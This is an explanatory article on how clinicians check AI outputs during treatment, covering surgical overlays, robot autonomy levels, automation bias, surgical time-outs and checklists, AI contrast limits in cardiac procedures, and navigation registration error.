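# Human verification of AI-assisted clinical decisions made during treatment

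## What does it mean to check an AI-assisted decision during treatment?

Human verification of AI-assisted clinical decisions means that a person checks whether a particular output of an artificial intelligence (AI) system is correct for this patient at this moment, before or while somebody acts on it. The output may be a coloured outline on a surgical video, a redrawn radiotherapy plan, a warning that blood pressure is about to fall, or the movement of a robot's arm. Clinicians have always checked their machines, but AI outputs are harder to check than most because many are estimates whose basis nobody in the room can inspect, and because during treatment they arrive while the clinician is busy with something else.

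### One operation, from planning to closure

In May 2026, surgeons at the National Hospital for Neurology and Neurosurgery in London removed an 11 mm tumour from the pituitary gland of Rhys Hibbert, a 48-year-old who faced going blind without surgery. The gland lies behind the nasal cavity, directly beneath the optic nerves, and surgeons reach it by passing an endoscope (a thin camera) through the nose. According to The Next Web's *London surgeons remove brain tumour in first AI-assisted operation of its kind* (2026), an AI system analysed the camera feed live and helped the team recognise nerves, blood vessels and instruments. The surgeons stayed in full control. The hospital has released no accuracy figures. Hibbert's sight recovered, but the brain tumour charity brainstrust cautions that a single case cannot show that the AI was responsible.

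The London system worked on live video. Other teams have tested AI for other stages of surgery, so we can imagine a similar operation that uses all of these systems and ask what someone could check at each stage.

Days before the operation, software estimates the patient's risk of complications and proposes a route to the tumour. The surgeon can compare the proposal with the scans and postpone the operation if something looks wrong. This is a pre-procedure check, which the team completes before the treatment step begins, while there is still time to stop and correct a mistake. In theatre, the team aligns the scan with the patient's position, which is called registration, so that a navigation screen can show where an instrument is inside the head. Target registration error is the distance in millimetres between where the system places a point of anatomy and where that point really is. The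 team then takes a time-out, a pause before incision in which the whole team confirms the patient, procedure and site aloud.

Once surgery starts, checking becomes real-time oversight, which means watching the system's output or actions during the procedure with the power to reject, correct or stop them. The anaesthetist may see a warning of low blood pressure some minutes before it happens. *Artificial intelligence and machine learning approaches for patient safety in complex surgery* describes a trial of 60 patients in which such a warning system cut the depth and duration of low pressure about fourfold. The surgeon compares the overlay, the AI markings drawn on the live image, with the tissue underneath. The hospital could also set a hold point, a planned stop before an irreversible step such as removing the bone in front of the gland. The step may not proceed until somebody has done a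 specified check.

Next, a neural network classifies a sample of the tumour. One such network took under 2.5 minutes and correctly classified 94.6% of brain tumour specimens. A pathologist can examine the same tissue to check the result. At closure, a camera system counts the instruments to make sure none is left inside the patient, and a nurse counts them too.

Some of these checks are much harder than others. Anyone can recount instruments, but assessing an overlay takes years of training. The blood pressure warning is about something that has not happened yet, so the anaesthetist can only judge whether it is plausible.

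### What the AI is there to do

What it means to check a decision depends largely on the AI's role. The AI may only provide information, as the London overlay did. A similar system called Eureka, at St Mark's National Bowel Hospital, also in London, colours nerves and connective tissue on the screen during bowel surgery, according to LNWH's *Eureka moment for surgeon*. The surgeon still decides what to do about the nerves.

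An AI that recommends goes further and proposes a choice. During the research phase, Danyal Khan, the surgical resident who led the work on the pituitary operation, imagined an assistant that has watched hundreds of expert videos and can indicate that most experts would now move on to the next phase of the operation (The National, *UCL surgeons pioneer AI-aided brain tumour operation*, 2026).

An AI that acts changes the treatment directly. The standard case is closed-loop control, in which a device repeatedly measures the patient and adjusts treatment on its own, as when a pump changes a drug dose in response to a monitor.

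When the AI informs or recommends, nothing happens until a person agrees, so a recommendation is not carried out if the clinician is distracted. An override, the clinician's decision to reject or replace what the AI recommends or does, then requires nothing beyond the decision itself. When the AI acts, treatment continues unless a person interferes, even if the clinician is distracted. Someone has to notice the problem in time and complete a takeover, in which a human resumes control from a system that was acting on its own.

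Information shown to a surgeon can also act as a recommendation. A surgeon who sees a nerve highlighted in colour may assume that the uncoloured tissue beside it is safe to cut. For this reason, *Artificial Intelligence for Automated Recognition of Hepatocystic Anatomy During Laparoscopic Cholecystectomy*, a review of AI in gallbladder surgery, warns designers against "green-light language".

### Checking an output is not approving a product

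Hospitals also validate AI products, and it is easy to mistake validation for verification. To validate a product, developers and hospital staff define its intended use and then measure its performance on data that played no part in building it, for the relevant groups of patients and on the local equipment. *Operationalizing AI-Enabled Cardiovascular Biomarkers* sets out these steps. (Engineers also use the word "verification" for one of them, the test that a device works as designed, which is a separate sense of the word.)

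Validation measures a system's average performance. If a system outlines the carotid artery correctly in 97 out of 100 patients, that may be a good reason to buy it, but it does not tell the surgeon whether the outline is correct for the patient on the table. In *The Cognitive Transaction*, a paper on AI in anaesthesia, Warner, Stucky and colleagues (2026) describe the encounter that matters as "this output, this patient, this second", and argue that researchers have mostly studied the models and the organisations around them instead.

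General oversight is broader again, covering who may use a system, who monitors it over time and who can switch it off. The law requires some of this oversight. A hospital can have a validated product and a named overseer while nobody checks the output that a surgeon is about to follow. *Oversight asymmetry in AI-assisted clinical documentation* argues that oversight is meaningful when the reviewer has the knowledge and the means to intervene, and that a formal decision point does not guarantee either.

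Two common labels describe when a person reviews an AI tool's work. *Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems* calls an arrangement "human-in-the-loop" when a person reviews each output and decides whether to use it, and "human-on-the-loop" when the tool acts first and staff review its actions afterwards. A surgeon who watches a robot cut bone fits neither label neatly, because the review happens during the action.

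Some AI outputs cannot be verified at all. Warner and colleagues compare a pulse oximeter reading of 88% with an AI risk score of 0.73. The oxygen reading describes the patient's present state, which the anaesthetist can confirm by other means, whereas the score predicts an event that may never happen, using statistical patterns from patients the anaesthetist never saw. If the anaesthetist treats the patient and the event does not occur, the anaesthetist cannot easily tell whether the treatment worked or the warning was false.

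### The four outcomes of a check

Where an output can be right or wrong, and a clinician can accept or reject it, a check has four possible outcomes.

| | The AI output is right | The AI output is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Clinician accepts it** | Right output accepted | False acceptance |
| **Clinician rejects it** | False rejection | Wrong output rejected |

False acceptance is the more dangerous error in most surgery, because a surgeon who accepts a wrong outline can cut a nerve. False rejection usually means losing time or useful help, although rejecting a correct warning of bleeding can also do serious harm.

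Two surgeons can judge AI outputs with the same accuracy but act on different numbers of wrong ones. Suppose 950 of 1,000 outputs are right. A surgeon who accepts them all is correct 950 times, an accuracy of 95%. A second surgeon rejects 40 of the 50 wrong outputs but also rejects 40 right ones. That surgeon makes 910 correct acceptances and 40 correct rejections, which is also 95%. The first surgeon acted on 50 wrong outputs and the second on 10.

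The remedy is to report both how often people accept correct output and how often they catch incorrect output, as *From Process to Evidence* (2026) recommends for legal AI. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) similarly argue against measuring only agreement with the AI, since a person who simply complies with an accurate system will score well. They found only 22 studies that measured whether people relied on AI appropriately, and 20 of those tested novices. A more accurate AI also makes fewer errors, so a hospital must wait longer to learn whether its staff would catch one.

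Some systems can also abstain, which means they give no output when their confidence is too low and the decision passes to a person. Abstention should reduce false acceptances, but it leaves clinicians without help in the hardest cases.

### Too much trust, and too little

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny, even when other evidence contradicts it. Researchers first described it in aviation, according to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning. The review's clearest example is a mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, in which even very experienced radiologists' accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5% when a supposed AI suggested the wrong category. The suggestions were simulated and wrong unusually often, so the size of the drop does not carry over to practice, but the experiment shows that expertise does not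 fully protect against automation bias.

*The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* distinguishes two kinds of mistake that the bias produces. In an error of commission, the clinician follows wrong advice. In an error of omission, the clinician fails to act because the AI gave no prompt. Errors of omission deserve particular attention in surgery, because an overlay that misses a blood vessel shows nothing there, and the surgeon accepts the blank area without making a decision about it.

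Clinicians can also make the opposite mistake and neglect good advice. *Advancing Perioperative Medicine With AI* (Rohatgi and Mathur, 2026) cites a randomised trial, Perioperative ORACLE, in which clinicians with access to AI predictions of complications did no better than those without, because they anchored to their own predictions. The London pituitary team's earlier work may contain a milder case. The Next Web reports that in a test on still images, AI help raised people's scores for marking anatomy from 70.7% to 77.5% on a measure of overlap, while the model alone scored 79.1%. If those figures are comparable, people didn't use some of the model's good outlines.

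A hospital wants clinicians to accept or reject each AI output according to whether it is correct. Distrust does not cure automation bias, since the same group, or even the same person, can both rely on AI too much and distrust it too much. In *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, a pilot study mostly of nurses, participants trusted the incorrect recommendations less but still accepted half of them. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 57 studies, includes cases in which trust collapsed after people saw an error, even though the system was performing within its expected range.

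### Why treatment differs from diagnosis

Much of this evidence comes from people reading images or short case descriptions, with time to think. A radiologist who doubts an AI reading can open an older scan or ask a colleague. Warner and colleagues argue that there is almost no time to deliberate in critical moments of an operation, and Rohatgi and Mathur note that assessing an output takes time away from the patient.

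Some steps in treatment are also irreversible. *Mini-review on human-centered assurance in robot-assisted orthopedics and neurosurgery* (Cho, Zou and colleagues, 2026) gives the removal of bone as an example. An alert may be accurate but useless if it appears after the drill has gone too far. The surgeon is holding the instruments and watching the screen that shows the overlay, so consulting a second source means looking away or asking someone else.

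The anatomy also changes during surgery. The brain shifts, and soft tissue deforms as the surgeon pulls and cuts. A navigation display that was correct at the start can be wrong an hour later even if the software is working properly, so a check made before the procedure cannot be relied on throughout it.

Unlike a radiologist, a surgeon who doubts an outline can check it by moving the camera, rinsing away blood or gently probing the tissue. It is hard to know when to pause the operation to do this.

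### How much the machine does by itself

As a machine does more by itself, clinicians have fewer natural occasions for that kind of doubt. *Medical robotics* (Yang, Cambias and colleagues, 2017) proposed six levels of autonomy that researchers still use.

| Level | Division of work | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0: No autonomy | The robot follows the user's commands | A surgical robot that scales the surgeon's hand movements |
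| 1: Robot assistance | The human keeps continuous control while the robot guides or assists | Virtual limits that constrain where a tool can go |
| 2: Task autonomy | The human starts a specific task and the robot performs it | A robot that sews a running suture where the surgeon has indicated |
| 3: Conditional autonomy | The system generates strategies and the human selects or approves one | A powered artificial leg that senses the wearer's wish to move and adjusts |
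| 4: High autonomy | The robot makes medical decisions under a qualified doctor's supervision | A "robotic resident" that operates under a senior surgeon |
| 5: Full autonomy | The robot needs no human | A robot that performs an entire operation, which in 2017 was science fiction |

At level 1, the surgeon checks continuously by operating. From level 2 upwards, the surgeon checks mainly when starting a task or approving a plan, and watches in between.

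Writers disagree about how autonomous surgery has become. In *Levels of autonomy in FDA-cleared surgical robots*, Lee, Baker and colleagues (2024) found 49 surgical robots cleared by the US Food and Drug Administration up to 2023. They placed 42 at level 1, four at level 2, three at level 3 and none higher. Jacobs (2026), in *Rapid AI Integration in Surgery Raises Safety and Governance Concerns*, writes that robot-assisted surgery has reached level 4. Gumbs, Croner and Couffinhal (2026), in *Surgery 4.0*, agree, citing laser eye surgery and robotic bone milling as examples. They also place the cardiac pacemaker at level 5 "in all but name".

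Researchers disagree about how autonomous bone-milling robots are. Lee and colleagues put one at level 3 because the surgeon reviews the plan before the robot carries it out. Gumbs and colleagues put such robots at level 4 because the machine, rather than the surgeon's hand, removes the bone. The original definition of level 4 depends on who makes the medical decisions, which favours level 3. *Evolving surgical teams in the age of artificial intelligence and robotics* (2026) also describes current surgical robots as directly controlled by clinicians, with limited autonomy for single tasks.

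The levels are a poor guide to risk. The London overlay would rank near the bottom of the scale because it didn't move anything, but a wrong outline beside the optic nerve could cause a patient to lose their sight.

### Sense, think, act

The kind of output a system produces helps determine what needs checking. Cho and colleagues borrow a division from robotics into three functions: sensing where instruments and anatomy are, thinking (analysing this information and recommending a course of action), and acting by moving or applying force.

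Sensing outputs include registration, instrument positions and coloured anatomy. The surgeon checks these against physical reality, for example by confirming that the tip of the probe is where the screen shows it. Thinking outputs include a proposed screw path or a suggestion to move on to the next phase. There may be no physical fact to compare these with, so the surgeon needs the reasons for the proposal, or at least an indication of how confident the system is. Cho and colleagues found that most methods for explaining such recommendations in robotic surgery are still concepts. For now, the surgeon usually has to transfer an AI suggestion into robot commands by hand, which is slow but gives a person one more chance to notice a mistake. Acting outputs are movements and forces. The team can preview them in simulation or limit them with virtual boundaries, but once the robot touches the patient,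 any harm from an error is immediate.

An error at one step of this sequence carries into the steps after it. If the registration is off by 4 mm, a precise robot following a sound plan will place a screw 4 mm from where it belongs. Cho and colleagues write that robots typically carry out a plan without independently testing whether the registration is valid, so the error reaches the patient unless the system or the operator detects it. Even if a surgeon studies the planned path carefully and approves it correctly, a registration error can put the actual path through the wrong piece of bone.

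## What can be checked before a procedure, and what must wait until it is under way?

Some errors, such as a faulty registration, arise only after a surgeon has approved the plan. Others are present in a tool or a plan for weeks, and anyone with time to look could find them. Before treatment begins, the hospital can test the tool on its own patients and equipment, a clinician can review the tool's output for the particular patient, and the team can confirm the essentials aloud at the time-out.

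### Testing a tool on local patients

Acceptance testing means that a hospital runs a tool on its own patients and equipment before clinicians rely on it. A model that works well where its developers built it may do worse elsewhere if the patients are older, the scanner produces slightly different images or the laboratory reports results in other units. Developers often do not test for this. Rohatgi and Mathur cite a review of 103 machine-learning tools that make predictions about surgical patients. Researchers had validated 75% of the tools at a single centre, and only 13% on outside data.

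*Implementation of an Electronic Health Records–Based Safe Contrast Limit* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes a tool tested locally at Cedars-Sinai Medical Center in Los Angeles. The tool calculates how much contrast is safe during percutaneous coronary intervention, in which a cardiologist threads a catheter to the heart and opens a narrowed artery. The cardiologist needs contrast, a dye, to see arteries on X-ray, but too much of it can injure the kidneys. The tool bases its calculation on facts such as age and kidney function from the patient's electronic record.

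The researchers compared the tool's predictions with what happened to the hospital's own patients. The tool sorted patients into risk groups well. Based on the original model, the researchers expected kidney injuries in 21.4% of high-risk patients, 8.2% of the middle group and 3.5% of low-risk patients, and the hospital saw 20.4%, 9.4% and 4.4%. The tool did much worse for individuals. Its predictions were right for 64.1% of patients, and only 18.7% of the patients predicted to have an injury had one. Since 11.7% of all patients had an injury, always predicting no injury would have been right 88.3% of the time. A cardiologist who knows these figures can treat a warning as a reason for care without expecting most of the flagged patients to have an injury.

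Yuan and colleagues also excluded 54.2% of the procedures at Cedars-Sinai, mostly because the patient went home the same day or had no blood test afterwards. Without a blood test, nobody knows whether the procedure harmed the kidneys, so the tool's accuracy for the excluded procedures is unknown. Other hospitals will have the same problem with any tool whose predictions they can confirm only in patients who stay.

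Acceptance testing can expose a failure that affects many patients, such as a model that misreads images from the local camera, but not a single wrong outline for a patient who has not arrived yet. The results also become outdated. *Artificial intelligence in the cath lab* (Padda, Sharma and colleagues, 2026), a review of AI in heart catheter procedures, warns that a model's performance may decline as patients and clinical practice change, so hospitals have to keep monitoring it.

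### Reviewing the plan for one patient

In the days or hours before a procedure, a clinician has time to compare the AI's output with the scans, the record and the patient, and to repeat a test if something looks wrong. The obvious errors to look for are in the inputs, such as a scan taken before the tumour grew or a plan for the left side when the disease is on the right.

A reviewer can also supply facts missing from the model's inputs. Fischer, Valencia and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of Artificial Intelligence Clinical Decision Support Tools on Complications*, describe ePRISM, another tool that sets contrast limits, and suggest that a future version might account for contrast the patient has recently received for other scans. Until then, a nurse who knows that the patient had a contrast scan yesterday has good reason to distrust the limit.

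Reviewers are less useful when they produce a rival estimate from the same data. Yuan and colleagues surveyed eight cardiologists before introducing their tool. All eight considered kidney function, diabetes and age when judging a patient's risk, but they often left out anaemia, heart failure and shock, which also matter. A cardiologist who replaces the calculated limit with such an estimate may end up with a worse one. The anchoring in the Perioperative ORACLE trial suggests the same problem.

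Anatomical plans are easier to review than risk scores, because the reviewer can lay the proposed screw path or outline over the scan and see whether it crosses a nerve. This only checks the plan against the scan, so surgeons use registration checks in theatre to test whether the scan still matches the patient.

### One minute before the incision

The time-out leaves almost no time for this kind of work. Zagarese, Hernandez and colleagues (2025), in *The surgical time-out*, observed 60 heart surgery teams and found that their time-outs lasted 61 seconds on average and ranged from 14 to 127 seconds. Teams that rated the time-out as more useful spent longer on it. In *Prospective Investigation of the Operating Room Time-Out Process*, most time-outs took less than a minute, and in 10.2% of them at least one team member was actively distracted. Ten time-outs did stop because of a safety concern.

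In a one-minute time-out, the team can confirm that the plan on the screen is for the right patient and the right side of the body. They can also announce a number, such as a contrast limit. Nobody can assess a screw path through the spine in that minute, so the team can only confirm that somebody reviewed the plan earlier.

People miss errors even in simple facts. Two paediatric surgeons in Germany tested this by planting false statements in 120 time-outs over 16 months, including wrong names, wrong sides and invented allergies. Their colleagues did not know about the experiment. The teams went through every item on the checklist every time, yet they challenged only 54% of the errors. The surgeons corrected the rest themselves before operating. Teams noticed a wrong sex in 77% of cases and a wrong age in 30%. Anaesthetists raised 64% of the challenges, trainee surgeons 6% and medical students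 1%. The experiment could not determine whether the juniors noticed fewer errors or kept quiet about them.

This result comes from one hospital, but it matters for AI because the team had these facts on paper in front of them, and a subtly wrong AI plan would be harder to spot.

The time-out can also come too late to prevent an error. Between June 2004 and December 2006, surgical teams in one US state reported 174 cases in which they had begun the wrong procedure or begun a procedure on the wrong patient or body part. In 29 of these cases, a contributing error occurred during an anaesthetic step before any planned time-out.

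### Do surgical checklists prevent harm?

The time-out is the middle part of the World Health Organization's (WHO) Surgical Safety Checklist, a 19-item list that also covers the minutes before anaesthesia and the end of the operation. Hospitals around the world adopted the checklist after *A surgical safety checklist to reduce morbidity and mortality* (2009), a study of hospitals in eight cities, reported large benefits. *Transforming surgical care and safety* (Reddy, Bains and colleagues, 2025) summarises the study's results, which compare patients before and after the hospitals introduced the checklist.

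Two later studies differ on how far those benefits carry over. *Effect of the World Health Organization Checklist on Patient Outcomes* (Haugen, Søfteland and colleagues, 2015) covers five surgical specialties at two Norwegian hospitals, where the checklist was introduced in a random order, which makes it less likely that some general improvement in care explains the result. *Introduction of surgical safety checklists in Ontario, Canada* (2014) covers more than 200,000 procedures at 101 hospitals, in the three months before and after each hospital adopted a checklist.

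| Study | Complications, before and after | Deaths, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Eight cities | 11% and 7% | 1.5% and 0.8% |
| Norway | 19.9% and 11.5% | 1.6% and 1.0% (not statistically significant) |
| Ontario | 3.86% and 3.82% (not statistically significant) | 0.71% and 0.65% (not statistically significant) |

A shortage of patients does not fully explain Ontario's null result, because the study was large enough to rule out a fall of much more than 10% in the odds of complications. In Norway, the rate fell by about 42%. The very different starting rates suggest that the researchers also counted complications differently.

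One explanation is that many Ontario teams filled in the form without doing the checks. The Hospitalist's *Self-reported '100%' compliance unlikely* reports on an editorial by Lucian Leape of the Harvard School of Public Health, who doubted that hospitals used the checklist as fully as they claimed. AHRQ PSNet, a patient safety site run by a US government agency, attributes the Norwegian success to careful, structured implementation. Another explanation is that weak study designs exaggerate the benefit. *The Role of WHO Surgical Checklists in Reducing Postoperative Adverse Outcomes* reviewed 13 studies, none of them a randomised trial. That criticism applies less to the Norwegian trial, so it seems likely that a well-run checklist prevents some complications and that a mandate to use one may prevent very few.

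Many hospitals use the checklist poorly. Reddy and colleagues cite a study in Sri Lanka in which staff fully completed about 34% of checklists and senior consultants took part in about 7%. In *Compliance and completeness of WHO Surgical Safety Checklist*, an audit at a neurosurgical centre in Nepal, teams held a time-out in 67% of emergency operations. Periop Leader (2025) describes a study in which teams failed to display essential images in over half of procedures. That item is the most directly relevant to AI, because the team needs the scan in view to notice that a plan belongs to another patient.

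Checks earlier in the patient's stay may bring further benefit. In a non-randomised trial of 9,009 procedures in three surgical departments, complications and emergency reoperations fell when staff added a further checklist before the operation. None of these studies measured how often a team catches a wrong AI output.

### Why two wrong operations prove so little

If teams skip the time-out, a hospital can force them to do it. *Use of electronically mediated time out to reduce wrong surgery* (Mathias, 2016) describes a hospital system that put a checklist on large screens in theatre and made staff complete it between the patient's arrival and the incision. Staff finished 97% of the checklists within two minutes, and none took longer than five.

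In the six years before the system was introduced, surgeons performed 253,838 operations and twice did the wrong operation or operated on the wrong patient or site. In the five years after, they performed 243,939 operations and made none of these errors. The researchers combined these counts with rates from other hospitals and estimated an 84% probability that the true error rate was lower with the system.

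The drop from two wrong operations to zero could be chance, even though it sounds better than 84%. If the system had no effect, each of the two could equally have occurred anywhere among the 497,777, and the chance that both would fall in the earlier period is about 0.51 × 0.51, or 26%. A single wrong operation in the later period would have undone most of the apparent improvement.

More patients would help, but a single hospital could not treat enough of them. To have the usual 80% chance of detecting that a system had halved so low a rate, researchers would need roughly six million operations before the change and six million after, which would take more than two centuries at this hospital's pace.

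The same arithmetic applies to serious harm from AI outputs if such harm is rare. A hospital that has used an overlay for two years without cutting a nerve has learned very little about whether its surgeons would notice an incorrect overlay. Planted errors are much more informative. The German experiment needed only 120 of them to establish that teams were missing almost half.

### What changes after the check

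Padda and colleagues point out that during a heart catheter procedure, the patient's condition, the measurements and the cardiologist's strategy can all change by the minute, while most risk scores are calculated beforehand and not updated.

Some of these changes are obvious. If an artery starts to bleed, everyone in the room knows, and blood may cover the anatomy that an overlay is supposed to mark. A surgeon who finds that the tumour has spread and decides to remove more tissue also knows that the plan has changed. But the team, busy with the new problem, may keep using an output it approved before the change. Planning a recheck for such changes can deal with this, because the team will know when the recheck is due.

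Other changes give no signal. If the patient's head slips slightly in its clamp or the brain shifts, the navigation screen looks the same as before. A pressure sensor can fail and still produce a believable reading, and software that depends on it will keep calculating from that reading. The team therefore has to schedule checks at intervals or before particular steps, even when nothing seems wrong.

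Some early checks go out of date much faster than others. The patient's identity stays confirmed for the whole operation, but a check of a soft organ's position may stay accurate only until the surgeon next pulls on the organ.

### An early limit with a live reminder: ePRISM

ePRISM, made by Terumo Health Outcomes, joins an early check to a live one. Fischer and colleagues studied it at a hospital in Kettering, Ohio. Before the procedure, the software takes 23 variables from the health record, estimates the patient's risk of kidney injury and sets a maximum volume of contrast. A nurse reviews the estimate, tells the patient which drugs to stop and how much to drink, and may ask the patient to come early for fluids.

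At the time-out, the team states the risk and the limit aloud. During the procedure, the cardiologist gets a reminder when the total contrast used approaches 80% of the limit. If the limit is 100 mL, the reminder comes at about 80 mL. With about 20 mL left, the cardiologist may finish quickly, switch to imaging from inside the artery, which needs less contrast, or leave a second narrowed vessel for another day.

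Fischer and colleagues looked back at 642 patients who had the procedure in the first year. The rate of kidney injury fell from 10% in the year before ePRISM to 2.18%, or 14 patients. The average hospital stay fell from 3.44 to 1.79 days. Bleeding also became less common, but that change was not statistically significant.

There are reasons to doubt that the tool caused all of this striking result. The paper compares it with an average from the previous year but does not describe the patients behind that average, who may have been sicker. The hospital also changed several things at once, including its advice to patients and its use of fluids, either of which could protect the kidneys even without a limit on contrast.

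This injury can also go undetected, because doctors diagnose it from a blood test in the days after the procedure. Of the 14 injuries found, 13 were in hospitalised patients, who made up 39.1% of all patients. That is about 5% of hospitalised patients and 0.3% of everyone else. Hospitalised patients are sicker, which explains some of the gap, but patients who go home quickly may also miss the test. Fischer and colleagues do not report how many patients were tested. If the hospital began sending people home sooner, it would find fewer injuries even if just as many occurred.

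Studies with better comparisons have found smaller effects. *Effect of Clinical Decision Support With Audit and Feedback* (2022) is a randomised trial in Alberta, Canada, in which 34 cardiologists were randomly assigned different dates to start receiving advice on contrast and fluids. According to Cardiac Interventions Today's *Terumo’s ePrism Platform Studied for AKI Prevention During Coronary Angiography* (2022), the advice came from ePRISM. Kidney injury occurred after 7.2% of procedures with the programme and 8.6% without it. After adjustment for changes over time, the difference was 2.3 percentage points. The cardiologists also received training and feedback on their own results, so the benefit cannot be attributed to the software alone.

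At Cedars-Sinai, a tool displayed the contrast limit on screen before the procedure and every 30 minutes while the patient was in the catheter laboratory. The rate of kidney injury went from 11.8% to 11.7%, and Yuan and colleagues found no effect when they compared the hospital with 15 others without the tool. Cardiologists used slightly less contrast but were no less likely to exceed the limit.

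Paying attention to kidney injury may do much to prevent it. *Sustained improvements after intervention* describes a randomised trial in which coaching the teams and giving them dashboards of their results cut the odds of kidney injury by 46%.

Whether ePRISM is AI depends on how broadly one uses the term. Fischer and colleagues call it AI, but their description of it as a "weighted multiple-variable model" with proprietary details could equally fit a conventional risk score. Padda and colleagues note that it mainly supports a workflow around the procedure and does not continuously adapt during it. The 80% reminder compares a running total with a fixed limit, which does not change even if the patient's blood pressure collapses halfway through and the kidneys become more vulnerable.

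*Impact of a Continuous Quality Improvement Committee on Outcomes for Patients* describes a hospital that uses a much simpler rule. It multiplies a standard measure of kidney function by 3.7 to get the contrast limit in millilitres, and encourages cardiologists to pause at about half that limit. For a patient whose kidney function is 40, the limit is 148 mL, which anyone in the room can verify. With ePRISM, staff can verify how much contrast they have used, but not whether the limit itself is right. Fischer and colleagues did not test whether the more complex model protects more kidneys than a simple formula, so it is hard to say what patients gain from a limit that staff cannot check.

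### Early checks against live oversight

The two kinds of check find largely different errors.

| Error | Before the procedure | During the procedure |
|---|---|---|
| The tool performs poorly on local patients | Acceptance testing can reveal it | One surgeon sees too few cases to notice |
| The plan belongs to another patient | Plan review or the time-out can reveal it | The surgeon may notice, possibly after the incision |
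| The model lacks a relevant fact | A reviewer who knows the patient can supply it | The team has little time to search the record |
| Tissue moves after the scan | The error does not exist yet | Only a live check can reveal it |
| An overlay marks the wrong structure | The overlay does not exist yet | Only a live check can reveal it |
| A sensor fails midway | Staff can confirm only that it worked at the start | Only a live check can reveal it |

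The checks also differ in the time they take. Acceptance testing is slow. Yuan and colleagues needed nearly eight months after their tool's launch to collect 531 usable procedures, but no patient had to wait on the table for it. A time-out takes the whole team about a minute per operation, or roughly 4,000 hours over 243,939 operations, but hospitals can plan for that. A live check may take only seconds, but it is often needed when the surgeon is busiest, and usually only the surgeon or the anaesthetist can do it.

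A false alarm also does less harm before a procedure than during one. Wrongly rejecting a good plan beforehand may delay treatment by a day, but if a surgeon stops to question a correct overlay while an artery is bleeding, the patient loses more blood.

All of this favours checking before the procedure for any error that already exists by then. Surgeons have limited attention during an operation, and they should not have to use it to discover that someone loaded the wrong scan. A possible drawback is that a team that has formally approved a plan may look at it less critically later. The studies of checklists and contrast limits did not measure this.

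The conventional view is that the surgeon must remain the final check on errors that arise during the procedure. Padda and colleagues argue along these lines for clinicians in the catheter laboratory, partly because the law has not settled who is responsible for a decision that AI guides. There is also a good clinical argument. In 10 of the 14 kidney injuries in Ohio, the cardiologist had exceeded the recommended contrast limit. Fischer and colleagues suggest that this may have been necessary, since more of these patients had arrived with a major heart attack or in shock. Because a contrast limit does not account for what happens if the artery stays blocked, someone has to weigh the risk to the heart against the risk to the kidneys, and the cardiologist is the person able to do so.

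Rohatgi and Mathur agree that human judgement is paramount, but they are less confident that people can always exercise it. One of the unsolved problems they list for AI in surgery is where human oversight is essential and where it is not feasible. Their concern, again, is that judging an output takes time away from the patient. They ask designers to think harder about how outputs appear on screen, and to tell surgeons and anaesthetists what data and evidence went into the model.

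Whether the clinician can serve as the final check depends on the output. A cardiologist who gets a contrast reminder can stop injecting and think, so it makes sense to name the cardiologist as the final check. A surgeon trying to control bleeding cannot also study the coloured outline in an AI overlay, and a policy that names the surgeon as the final check does not give them time to do so. Before the procedure, the hospital can assign a second surgeon to watch the overlay, set a hold point before the cut, or have the team agree to switch the overlay off when blood covers the field.

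## How do surgeons check that a navigation system is accurate?

A surgeon who is about to drill into bone can stop first, unlike one who is trying to control bleeding, because the whole team knows the drilling is coming. That makes navigation a good candidate for a hold point, when someone checks that the instrument is where the screen shows it. There are two usual ways to check. The surgeon can touch a piece of anatomy with the pointer and see whether the pointer appears in the same place on the scan, or someone can judge how well the scan lines up with a new X-ray. Both methods can give the wrong answer. Researchers at Johns Hopkins University tested the second and found that people often misjudge the alignment, even when an AI helps them.

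### From the scan to the drill

Suppose a surgeon plans to put a screw into a patient's pelvis. Days before the operation, the patient has a CT scan, which gives a three-dimensional picture of the bone, and the surgeon draws the screw's path on it. On the day of the operation, the patient lies in a slightly different position, so the computer has the path but has no information about where the bone is now.

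The team takes an X-ray in theatre. The image is flat, so software has to work out which position of the three-dimensional bone would produce it, a process called 2D/3D registration. The software starts with a guess at the bone's position, calculates the X-ray that the CT scan would produce from there, and compares the result with the real X-ray. It then adjusts the guess slightly and tries again, changing three numbers that shift the bone and three that turn it, until no small change improves the match.

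The search can stop in the wrong place. In the spine, for example, neighboring vertebrae look alike, so a search that starts one level too high may stop there with a reasonable match. Cho, Do and colleagues (2025) write in *Explainable AI for Collaborative Assessment of 2D/3D Registration Quality* that registration software has improved a great deal but still occasionally gives inaccurate results, so a person has to check the alignment before anyone drills or places an implant. If that person accepts the alignment, a tracking system follows the drill and the screen shows its position on the scan.

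Other systems match points instead of images. With *Multimodal Image-based Robotic Assistance and Guidance Environment (MIRAGE)* (2026), an experimental navigation system, the operator uses a tracked stylus to touch markers that show up on the CT scan. The software finds the shift and rotation that bring the marker positions measured in the room closest to their positions on the scan, and scores the quality of the fit.

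### What three millimetres can do

The target registration error matters most where the surgeon is working. Suppose the system places the edge of a nerve at (10, 20, 30), measured in millimetres from a fixed corner, but the edge is really at (12, 21, 32). The differences are 2, 1 and 2 mm, so the error is √(2² + 1² + 2²) = 3 mm.

Suppose the plan leaves a gap of 2 mm between the drill and the nerve. If the 3 mm error shifts the drill straight towards the nerve, the drill goes 1 mm into it. If the error is in the opposite direction, the gap grows to 5 mm and the nerve is safe, so a good outcome doesn't show that the alignment was accurate. Cho and colleagues cite research that puts the largest acceptable error in spine surgery at between 0.0 mm, in the tightest places, and 3.8 mm, depending on the procedure.

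Researchers usually report the mean error over several landmarks, which can hide the error that matters. If two landmarks are each off by 1 mm and a third, beside a nerve, is off by 3.4 mm, the mean is 1.8 mm, which would pass a 2 mm limit.

In practice, a surgeon cannot measure the target registration error at a buried nerve, because that would require already knowing where the nerve is, which is what the navigation is for. Researchers can measure the error in cadavers or plastic models, where they have established the true positions separately. In theatre, the team has to rely on indirect signs.

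### Touching a landmark

The surgeon's simplest indirect check is to touch the tip of a pointer to a recognisable landmark, such as a bony ridge, and see whether the screen shows it in the same place. If the tip appears 4 mm above the bone, something is wrong and the team should register the patient again. The check takes seconds and doesn't require the surgeon to understand the software.

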